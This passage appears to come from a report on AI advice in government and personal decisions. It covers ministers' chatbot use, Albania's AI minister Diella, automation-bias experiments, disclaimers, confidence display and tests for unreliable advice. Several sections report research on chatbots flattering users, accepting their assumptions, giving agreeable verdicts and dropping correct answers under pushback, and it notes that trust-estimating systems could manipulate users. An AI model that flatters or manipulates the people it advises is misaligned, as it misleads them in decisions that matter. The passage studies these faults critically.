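Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointment in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Narayan does use ChatGPT privately for background research, which could still affect his decisions as a minister.

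In November 2026, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but that nobody had used the suggestions. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that the *Mail on Sunday* had published photographs relating to the incident. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone used the suggestions, because a speaker can follow one without copying its words.

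Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI for a second opinion: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. His spokesperson replied that he didn't give it sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. This reply addresses concerns about secrecy, but not about the chatbot's influence on him.

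Both of Kristersson's questions are sensible to ask a chatbot, because his staff can check its answer about what other countries have done, and he can judge the arguments for the opposite policy without having to trust their source.

However, a second opinion is worth much less if it depends on the first. Suppose a minister has to choose between two options. Her advisers pick the better one 80% of the time, and a chatbot that judges for itself picks it 70% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently and they agree, the chance that they are right is

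$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 90\%$$

If they disagree, the chance that the advisers are right falls to about 63%. She should still lean towards their choice, but she would be wise to ask them to look at it again. The chatbot's agreement is less informative if it sometimes just repeats the advisers' choice:

| How often the chatbot repeats the advisers' choice | Chance that the advisers are right when it agrees |
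|---|---|
| Never | 90% |
| Half the time | 84% |
| Always | 80% |

In the last row, the minister has learned nothing from the chatbot, but she may well feel more confident. This could easily happen in practice. She might reveal which option she prefers, which could lead the chatbot to agree with her, or her advisers might have used the same chatbot to write their briefing. Asking for the case against the advisers' choice, as Kristersson does, is a partial safeguard.

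### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet and award all public tenders, the contracts that private companies compete for. According to The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025), he said it would help make tenders "100 per cent free of corruption". His argument was about honesty rather than skill, since nobody can bribe or threaten a program. But people can still bribe or threaten the officials who write the tender specifications, maintain the program and choose its data.

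Diella, Albania's AI minister, began as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. Albania's information technology agency developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors now suspect that officials at the agency rigged tenders in return for bribes, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* adds that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and that nobody had yet been indicted. The allegations aren't evidence of a fault in Diella, but they do show that an incorruptible program offers little protection if the people in charge of it are corrupt.

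It is also unclear who would answer for Diella's mistakes. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the presidential decree on the new government made Rama directly responsible for Diella. But El País reports that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

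Diella's role has shrunk since the announcement. Within a week, a speech to parliament described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency.

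In November 2026, Rama presented a new procurement system with a second AI, Gjoni, alongside Diella. He said Diella would collect companies' documents from over 40 public registers and oversee the writing of specifications and the assessment of bids. But people will make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes Rama as saying that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. This makes the system much less remarkable than an AI that awards every contract, but also much safer, because a losing company can look for mistakes.

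The launch included a video message in Diella's name. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the message mentioned three million interactions with citizens and 160,000 documents issued before it turned to procurement. These figures measure how much people used Diella, not how often it was right. Of all these cases, the message comes closest to using an AI's record on one task to recommend it for a harder one. Someone who asks for a certificate can see whether the right one arrives, but it is much harder to tell whether the specifications for a hospital scanner favour one supplier.

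Rama's speech contained better figures for judging the new system. Tenders without open competition fell from 31% of all tenders in 2012 to 2.4% last year, so most of that improvement came before Diella was involved in procurement. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid. If the AI makes tenders fairer, more companies may decide to bid, and that share should fall. However, a contract can attract a single bid for innocent reasons, such as when only one company makes the product.

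### Suspected use

People sometimes infer from a document that officials used a chatbot to write it. In April 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment. The news site News24 then found that the draft cited journal articles that didn't exist. TimesLIVE's *Diko urges Malatsi to withdraw draft AI policy amid credibility concerns* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, ordered an investigation. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee for his department, told him to withdraw the draft and review it "without using ChatGPT this time". The government withdrew it, according to the Sunday Times' satirical column *Mampara of the week* (2026).

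Neither report mentions an official admitting to using AI. But chatbots are well known for inventing references, and it is hard to think of another likely explanation. Looking up an article takes a few minutes, yet nobody who read the draft before publication caught the invented ones. A better model would probably cite real articles, so its draft would pass a check like News24's even if the policy in it was bad.

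The evidence that officials consulted a chatbot is much weaker for the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. For many countries, the rate matched the American trade deficit with that country divided by American imports from it, then halved. People who asked chatbots for an easy way to set such tariffs got similar formulas, and some concluded that officials had done the same. But an official could easily arrive at this formula without help, and chatbots tend to suggest the obvious. The resemblance is therefore very weak evidence that anyone in the government consulted one.

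### Experiments on advice to officials

None of these cases shows how strongly a machine's advice affects an official's judgement. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in experiments where participants evaluated teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the prediction more often when it came from an algorithm.

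In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when it was unfavourable and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, because people follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

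A third experiment tested Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist this bias, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Like the other participants, the civil servants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, though they could still have relied too much on both.

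Selective adherence means following advice when it suits you and finding reasons to ignore it when it doesn't. The halo effect is a different problem, because a minister impressed by a chatbot's maths medal might follow its advice even when she dislikes it. Selective adherence could be worse with a chatbot than in these experiments, where the prediction was fixed. A minister who dislikes a chatbot's answer can push back or rephrase the question until she gets one she prefers, and then tell her colleagues that the AI agreed with her.

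Several studies of algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend found no clear tendency to defer to the algorithms. But Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found that people trusted such algorithms far more than human experts. Their trust was high even when the researchers told them that the algorithm did no better than ordinary people, or was unsuited to the task. If officials react similarly, telling them that a maths score is weak evidence of the quality of policy advice may not make them much more careful.

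### When a government takes the advice

Suppose a local council has to save money and asks a chatbot whether to cut a bus route or close a women's refuge. The chatbot may estimate the savings well, but no calculation can settle how many longer journeys to work are as bad as one woman with nowhere to go. Councillors and voters disagree about that. Any recommendation the chatbot makes depends on a value judgement about these harms, which the councillors may mistake for a finding of fact.

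The council's records can mislead the chatbot too, because they partly reflect earlier decisions. If the council advertised the refuge in only one part of town, its figures will show little demand elsewhere. A chatbot that analyses them correctly could still conclude that the refuge matters to few people.

Unlike the programmer who acts on advice about her own marriage, a woman who needs the refuge did not choose to ask a chatbot, and she may never find out that one had a part in closing it. The same is true of people seeking asylum in Britain, who are not told that the Home Office uses AI in their cases. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the department uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the applicant's case and the other searches for policy and information about the applicant's country.

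Open Rights Group campaigns against such uses of technology, so its conclusions need more caution than its figures. It found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that spot checks revealed a higher error rate than the pilot had. A small random sample can show roughly how often a tool makes mistakes, but it doesn't correct them for the other 997 applicants in every 1,000, whose summaries no expert has checked. Caseworkers may catch some errors by reading the full file, though the summaries are meant to save them from reading it.

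Secrecy also undermines the duty to give reasons. Governments often have to explain a decision so that the people it affects can challenge it. An applicant can't point out that a summary left something out if she doesn't know the summary exists. Chatbots also make reasons easy to produce. An official who has already decided to close the refuge can get a persuasive justification in seconds, and could have got an equally persuasive one for cutting the bus instead.

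Another danger arises when many offices consult the same few models. Suppose 20 councils face the same choice, and each has a 10% chance of getting bad advice. If they use separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, about two councils will go wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 100,000. If all 20 follow the same answer from the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all go wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the shared mistakes would be harder to notice because no council would have done anything different. A model gives varying answers to differently worded questions, and human advisers copy each other too, so the true risk lies between these two cases.

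### The case for use, and the rules

Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Ministers often have to discuss subjects they have never studied, and Kyle could get an explanation of antimatter faster from ChatGPT than from an official. A scientist in his department could check the explanation if it was important. A small council may have no specialist to ask. AI can also do work that would otherwise take officials months. According to Tech.eu, the British government says its tool Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. That claim comes from the tool's owner, but officials can check such analysis by reading a sample of the responses themselves.

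Ireland has set a fairly clear limit. The government published guidelines for public servants in 2025, and departments have since been writing their own policies. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) describes what ministers told parliament about them:

- The finance department's interim strategy rules out AI for generating official content, such as speeches, memos for the government and answers to parliamentary questions. Staff may use it only as an aid.
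- The health department does not allow generative AI for official work unless someone has assessed the risks and approved a business case.
- The department for children requires human oversight of anything drafted with AI, and staff must disclose its use.
- The enterprise department allows AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", but staff remain fully responsible for the result.

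Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that, in August 2026, departments were still forbidding staff to use AI to generate answers to members of parliament or the media.

Other governments have been slower to respond, or have relied on rules they already had. About a month after the story about Kyle, the Scottish Government (2025) said in reply to a question that it had issued no guidance on ChatGPT to ministers and officials since the story. The European Union's AI Act deals with the problem at the design stage by requiring developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias.

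Most of the Irish rules concern who writes documents. They prevent embarrassments like the invented references in South Africa and make it clear who is responsible for the text. But they do much less to limit a chatbot's influence on decisions. An official in the finance department could ask a chatbot which of three tax changes is best, accept its answer and write the memo herself. If AI is allowed as an aid, she may not have broken any rule, and the minister reading the memo couldn't tell that the recommendation came from a chatbot.

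## Telling users how reliable an AI is in each domain

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's score on very hard maths problems to a tenth of a percentage point, but the programmer can't look up a similar figure for the model's advice about husbands. A capability disclosure would list how well an assistant performs in each domain and the evidence for this, and mark the domains that have no evidence. It is useful only if it leads people to rely on the assistant more in some domains than in others.

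### What a user can find out now

Developers release most major models with a system card, a technical report on how they tested the model. Few lay users read one. They are more likely to see a launch announcement, a notice in the app, or a warning inside an answer.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra is detailed about maths and coding, but its evidence for better "judgment" is a test of unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance is closer to what the programmer needs, because it reports how often Claude flattered people on different subjects. But she would have to look for it, and it measures one fault in the advice without showing whether the advice helped anyone.

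Warnings inside answers reach more people. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), by Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, tested what 41 AI models advised in 19 mental health cases, described in the words of a clinician, a relative or the person affected. An AI judge found that 85% of the 35,055 answers advised seeing a professional, but only 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. The 85% may be too high. In a sample of answers where the judge also put the figure at 85%, human coders put it at 74%.

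Whether an answer to a patient included a disclaimer that the AI was not a doctor depended mostly on the model. The disclaimer appeared in 91% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus, 40% from Grok 4.6, 3% from Claude Opus 5 and none from GPT-5.6 Sol. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation. They tested the models through APIs rather than the consumer apps, which may show extra notices.

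### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant and publishes only the average:

| Domain | Share of the test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Health | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Law | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 77% | 85.5% |

If someone asks half her questions about health and half about law, her share of right answers would fall from 70% to 60% with the new version, even though its average test score is much higher. The test doesn't cover relationship advice, so that advice could get far worse without changing the average.

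Disclosing reliability by domain would avoid this. The sample below uses published results, including those of the Oxford medical trial and the experiment with BCG's consultants. These results come from several models, whereas a developer would have to fill it in for a single version. "Not measured" means that the row's study didn't measure it or that the row has no study.

| Domain | How answers were checked | Model alone | People using it | Model and date |
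|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths problems | A program compares final answers with a key | 97.6% right | Not measured | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Naming an illness | Written cases with known answers | 94.9% right | Under 34.5% right; over 40% with other methods | Three models from 2024 |
| Deciding what to do about an illness | The same cases | Just over 56% right | About 44% right; no worse with other methods | Three models from 2024 |
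| Business strategy | One invented case, chosen to mislead the AI | Not measured | 60–71% right; 84% without AI | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Relationships | A search of conversations for flattery | Flattery in 25% | Not measured | Claude, March–April 2026 |
| Legal advice on a real dispute | – | Not measured | Not measured | – |
| Choosing between policies | No agreed test | Not measured | Not measured | – |

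The fourth column matters most to users, but it needs a comparison to be useful. A reader who sees only "Under 34.5% right" might think the cases were just hard, so the table should also show that people without a chatbot did better. A developer could put a law exam score in the legal row but should label it as one, because it doesn't show that anyone with a dispute got a better result.

The table should also state who asked the questions. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the American regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked models an open question about what to recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. There may be good reasons not to suggest a prescription drug to a patient who hasn't asked about one. But if a developer tested only questions in a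 clinician's words, the published result wouldn't describe the answers patients get.

Dates matter because a product can change while its name stays the same. Only five of the 41 models in that study had a dated version that the researchers could specify, and developers can update some of the others without notice.

### Disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, not advice to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

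The decline in disclaimers is probably real, though the starting point is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 11% that Flathers and colleagues found in 2026 doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back, because differences in the questions and in how disclaimers were counted could easily account for the rise from 0.97%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was in both studies, and it gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health in the first but in no more than 24% for any group of users in the second.

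The remaining disclaimers were rarer where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines. For medical images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Even an accurate model can be wrong about a particular scan, though the pattern would make some sense if a disclaimer signalled low accuracy.

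More disclaimers would not necessarily help. What a warning tells the user depends on how much more often it appears on poor answers than on good ones:

$$\text{odds that the answer is poor, given a warning} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{poor})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{good})}$$

Suppose one answer in five is poor. If 95% of both good and poor answers carry a warning, the user learns nothing from it about whether a particular answer is poor. If 80% of poor answers and 10% of good ones carry it, the warning is eight times as likely on a poor answer as on a good one, and seeing it raises the chance that the answer is poor from 20% to 67%. Models advised relatives and patients to see a professional in 95% of Flathers's cases, including one of ordinary grief after a bereavement. That may be sensible advice, but it can't help a user tell a good answer from a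 poor one.

A constant warning might still remind people to think. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. One group saw a reminder under every answer to verify the information. In another, red highlighting marked words of which the model had been unsure. A third group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's:

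| What the researchers changed | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| Added a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted doubtful words | 52% | 38% |
| Only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it only just reached significance. Because the experiment tested three remedies on several measures, one such result could well be luck. The improvement also didn't recur when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, takes the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That interpretation fits the bean estimates better than the logic questions, where the reminder did seem to change behaviour.

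Participants saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as users get used to it, a problem they call alarm fatigue. The programmer may have seen a similar line under hundreds of working scripts before she asks about her husband.

Remedies can also make people ignore good advice. Let $p$ be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Let $a$ be the fall in how often people follow wrong advice, $b$ the fall in how often they follow right advice, and $h$ the harm of following wrong advice compared with missing right advice. The net benefit of a remedy is

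$$(1-p)\,h\,a - p\,b$$

For highlighting, $a$ is 0.18 and $b$ is 0.14, though $b$ could be due to chance. If the AI is right in half of disagreements and both mistakes are equally harmful, highlighting helps slightly. If the AI is right in 90% of them, highlighting is worthwhile only where following wrong advice does over seven times as much harm as missing right advice. Highlighting could therefore be useful for questions about medicines but a nuisance for spelling. A developer who doesn't know $p$ for relationship advice can't do this calculation, which is another reason to measure reliability in each domain.

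### Confidence figures and track records

In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), several people suggested that ChatGPT should show how confident it is in each answer. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, so someone has to be able to decide which answers were right. An assistant could meet this standard for tax calculations, but an 80% confidence score has no clear meaning for advice about whether to leave your husband.

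In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty to them made no difference. Displaying an overconfident assistant's confidence could therefore make users overconfident too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that developers must measure how people act on the confidence an AI displays, as well as checking that confidence against its accuracy.

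Another option is to tell people how often the AI has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants learned that a model had argued for a false answer four times in a row. Among participants who had been very confident in their own answer, the model then changed 21% of minds, compared with 44% without feedback. Among unsure participants, it changed 61%, compared with 89% without feedback in a separate experiment. Knowing about the bad record reduced reliance on the model, but most unsure participants still followed it, and the programmer asks because she too is unsure.

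None of these experiments tested a table of results by domain. The closest evidence comes from the quiz by Brand and colleagues, in which players overwhelmingly preferred a record on the same topic to one on a different topic. But those players had looked for a record, and most chatbot users never will, so a developer could show the relevant row when the subject changes. When the programmer moves from the household budget to divorce, the assistant might say that nobody has measured whether people who follow its relationship advice are better off. Visibly changing the assistant's style at that moment might help too, since using separate voices kept trust separate in the experiment with household lights.

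Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to see an overall score, the score for their domain, or no score, and comparing how often each group follows sound and faulty advice.

Showing sources is a popular alternative, but the evidence for it is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study in which sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers, while *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer. Both can be true, since sources help people who open them but may also reassure those who never look.

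### Getting people to think first

Some designs try to change how people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The researchers analysed 199 participants:

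| Share of answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Prompt to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts prevented a quarter of the mistakes people made by following the AI, without reducing overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people with a prompt still did much worse than people without any AI. Among people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, also showing its confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference.

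When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective ones. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, so the prompts may help other users less.

One approach is to interrupt people only when they trust the AI highly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients, 30 problems each, with a simulated AI that stated its confidence. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

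When people's trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. This cut reliance on wrong advice at those times by 10% to 23%, and final decisions became more accurate. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one setting it made people's decisions worse than they were with no intervention. A forced ten-second pause also worked when trust was high. When trust was below 5, giving reasons that supported the AI's answer also made people less likely to reject right answers.

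These results from small groups of 20 or 30 people are promising, but they depend on participants learning the right answer every time. An assistant would also have to estimate how much the programmer trusts it. The researchers tried to predict trust from each session's history, and their best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. They also warn that a system that can estimate users' trust could use that information to manipulate them.

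For personal advice, the simplest version would be to ask the programmer to write down what she would do, and why, before she sees the assistant's answer. She would do better to keep this note to herself until she has read the answer, because an assistant that tends to agree with its user may just repeat it.

Compulsory checks fail if people click through them. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, describe a tool that drafts reviews of scientific literature and makes the researcher approve each stage. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 people rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nobody observed whether they would skip the checks, but the ratings are still worrying because a single click could satisfy each checkpoint. Islam and colleagues suggest making people open a cited source or confirm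 particular claims at the stages where a mistake would matter most, and keeping lighter checks elsewhere.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to disclose an AI's capabilities. Articles 13 and 15 require providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and triaging emergency patients.

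These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The instructions go to the business or public body that uses the system. A job applicant whom the system rejects has no right under these articles to see the accuracy figure. The figure may not mean much anyway, because the provider has a lot of freedom to choose the measure. The professionals in Ma's experiment could have truthfully declared over 90% accuracy for programs that had never been tested on any employee who left.

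Most advice from general chatbots falls outside these rules. The programmer's question about her husband isn't a high-risk use, and neither is a chief executive's question about Poland or a minister's request for ideas on bus routes. Health is less clear-cut, because classification under EU law depends on the purpose the developer states. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness will usually count as a medical device and may be high-risk, while a general assistant that gives the same patient the same answer usually isn't. A firm that turns a general assistant into a tool for rejecting job applicants can legally become its provider, and would then have to state the tool's accuracy itself.

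The Act does require developers of general chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to regulators. Consumer law also forbids misleading claims, so a developer that invented an accuracy figure for legal advice could be breaking the law. But a developer that has never measured its chatbot's legal advice can advertise the chatbot's maths scores and not mention legal advice. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a row for every domain in which many people seek advice, even if the only entry is "not measured".

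## Deciding how far to rely on advice that cannot be checked

Someone with advice she can't check can usually still check parts of it, test the rest for common faults, and work out how reliable it would have to be. The same procedure suits a person, a firm or a public office:

1. Write down what you would do without the AI. Then split its advice into claims you can check and judgements you can't, and check the claims.
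2. Look for evidence of how well the AI answers the same kind of question.
3. Work out how often the advice would have to be right for following it to be worthwhile.
4. Test the advice on past cases if there are any, and look for faults that show up without an answer key.
5. Follow the advice, use it as one opinion among several, or set it aside.

For a recipe or a film, the procedure is more trouble than a bad answer would be.

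### Splitting the question and finding evidence

A firm that asks whether to expand into Poland can look up Polish wages and taxes, and can ask possible customers what they would buy. It can't check what the same money would have earned at home, and its owners have to decide for themselves how much risk they want. The programmer can ask a solicitor about the house and ask her husband whether he would see a counsellor. Advice based on a wrong claim may be wrong too, but the judgement may still be bad even if all the claims are right.

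A model's test scores can mislead people about how well it will answer a different form of question, even on the same subject. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when answering in its own words. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the written answers are closer to what a person with a legal problem needs. The models ranked almost the same on both tests, so the multiple-choice scores could help that person choose a model, but not judge whether any model was good enough. A lawyer could check the legal rules that the models cited, only about half of which were correct.

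### What a mistake would cost

Suppose that following good advice gains $g$ and following bad advice costs $c$, both compared with what you would otherwise do. If the advice is right with probability $p$, following it is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If a successful expansion gains the firm 1 million pounds and a failed one costs it 4 million, advice to expand must be right more than 80% of the time to be worth following. If the gain and the loss were equal, it would need to be right more than 50% of the time.

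To estimate $p$, the firm gives the AI files on past expansions by similar companies. The files contain only what the managers knew at the time. The AI recommends going ahead in 50 cases, and 41 of those expansions made money. That is 82%, so following the AI's advice would have gained an average of 0.82 − 0.18 × 4 = 0.10 million pounds per expansion.

But with only 50 cases, the result could owe a lot to luck. The 95% interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 69% to 90%. At 69% the firm would lose an average of 0.55 million pounds, and at 90% it would gain 0.50 million. An AI that was right only 75% of the time would do at least this well in about one test in six. The test therefore doesn't establish that the advice passes the threshold.

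More cases would narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 (82%) | 69–90% |
| 200 | 164 (82%) | 76–87% |
| 500 | 410 (82%) | 78–85% |
| 2,000 | 1,640 (82%) | 80.3–83.6% |

Few firms could find 2,000 comparable expansions. Testing a more accurate AI would take far fewer, since 46 right out of 50 would give a confidence interval of 81% to 97% for its accuracy.

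Changing the decision may be easier. The firm could sell to a few Polish customers for six months before opening an office there. Suppose a failed trial costs 1 million pounds instead of 4 million, and the delay cuts the gain from success to 0.8 million. The threshold falls to 1/(0.8 + 1), or about 56%, well below the bottom of the 50-case interval. This works only if six months is long enough to reveal a failure and the firm would then stop. For the programmer, a month at her sister's is easier to undo than selling the house, though the month away may also change the marriage.

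The firm's own judgement matters too. Suppose its managers had read the same 50 files and would have gone ahead in 35 cases, of which 33 succeeded. The AI would have changed their decision only in the other 15, of which 8 succeeded. That success rate of 53% is far below the threshold, although the AI was right in 82% of all 50 cases.

### When the AI already knows the outcome

An AI may do well on past cases because it has read how they ended. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, warns that models may have memorised facts from after the date of the decision they are meant to predict. If the AI recognised 10 of the 50 companies and got them right for that reason, it got only 31 of the other 40 right, or about 78%.

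Letting the AI search the web makes this harder to prevent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that search results restricted to an earlier date can still reveal what happened later. It also points out that people who choose test questions knowing the outcome tend to pick different ones than someone would have asked at the time.

The firm can use its own unpublished cases or ones that ended after the model was trained. It can also disguise well-known companies, drop any that the AI can still name, and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes write the case files. Even then, the cases include only companies that expanded, so the firm can't use them to tell how many companies were right to stay in their home market.

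### Tests that need no right answer

The programmer can look for contradictions in the AI's advice about her marriage, even though she has no known right answer to compare it with. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes this method for cases where nobody can easily establish the right answer. The tester changes a question in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known way, then checks whether the AI's answer matches that expectation.

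For example, she can describe the quarrel as her husband would, in a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this kind of test on 1,000 pairs of stories based on Reddit posts. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother told her side. The models had to give a one-word verdict on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The table shows how often they cleared both people:

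| Model | In the consumer app | Through the API, the connection developers use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |

Most research on sycophancy tests models through the API, so the programmer should test the app she uses. An assistant that clears both people isn't always mistaken, because sometimes neither is much to blame, and a one-word verdict can't express that. She should also compare whom the assistant blames, not just what it recommends, because advising both spouses to leave would look consistent even if it blamed a different one each time. An assistant that gives both spouses the same account of the marriage may still be wrong about it.

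She can also ask the question twice, once in her own words and once as neutrally as she can. *SyPS* (2026) warns that testing a model with a single neutral prompt may understate its sycophancy, because real users often express confidence, distress or a desire for validation. She should first repeat the question in identical words, because answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. Klem and Peters ran each pair through the apps three times and got the same result every time for 91% of pairs.

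Rewording a question won't reveal a fault that every version shares. A woman who asks "How should I tell my husband I'm leaving?" assumes that leaving is the right decision. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that 90% of models' replies accepted the assumptions behind requests for advice, compared with 60% of people's replies. At least one version of her question should therefore leave the decision open.

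Arguing with the assistant is a poor test of its advice. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) notes that models may abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so a changed answer doesn't show that the first one was wrong. She would learn more by starting a new conversation and asking for the strongest case for staying and the facts that would settle the matter. This is especially useful if she liked the original advice, because people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A language model can argue persuasively for almost anything, so a persuasive case for staying is not evidence that she should stay, but it may include facts or questions she had overlooked.

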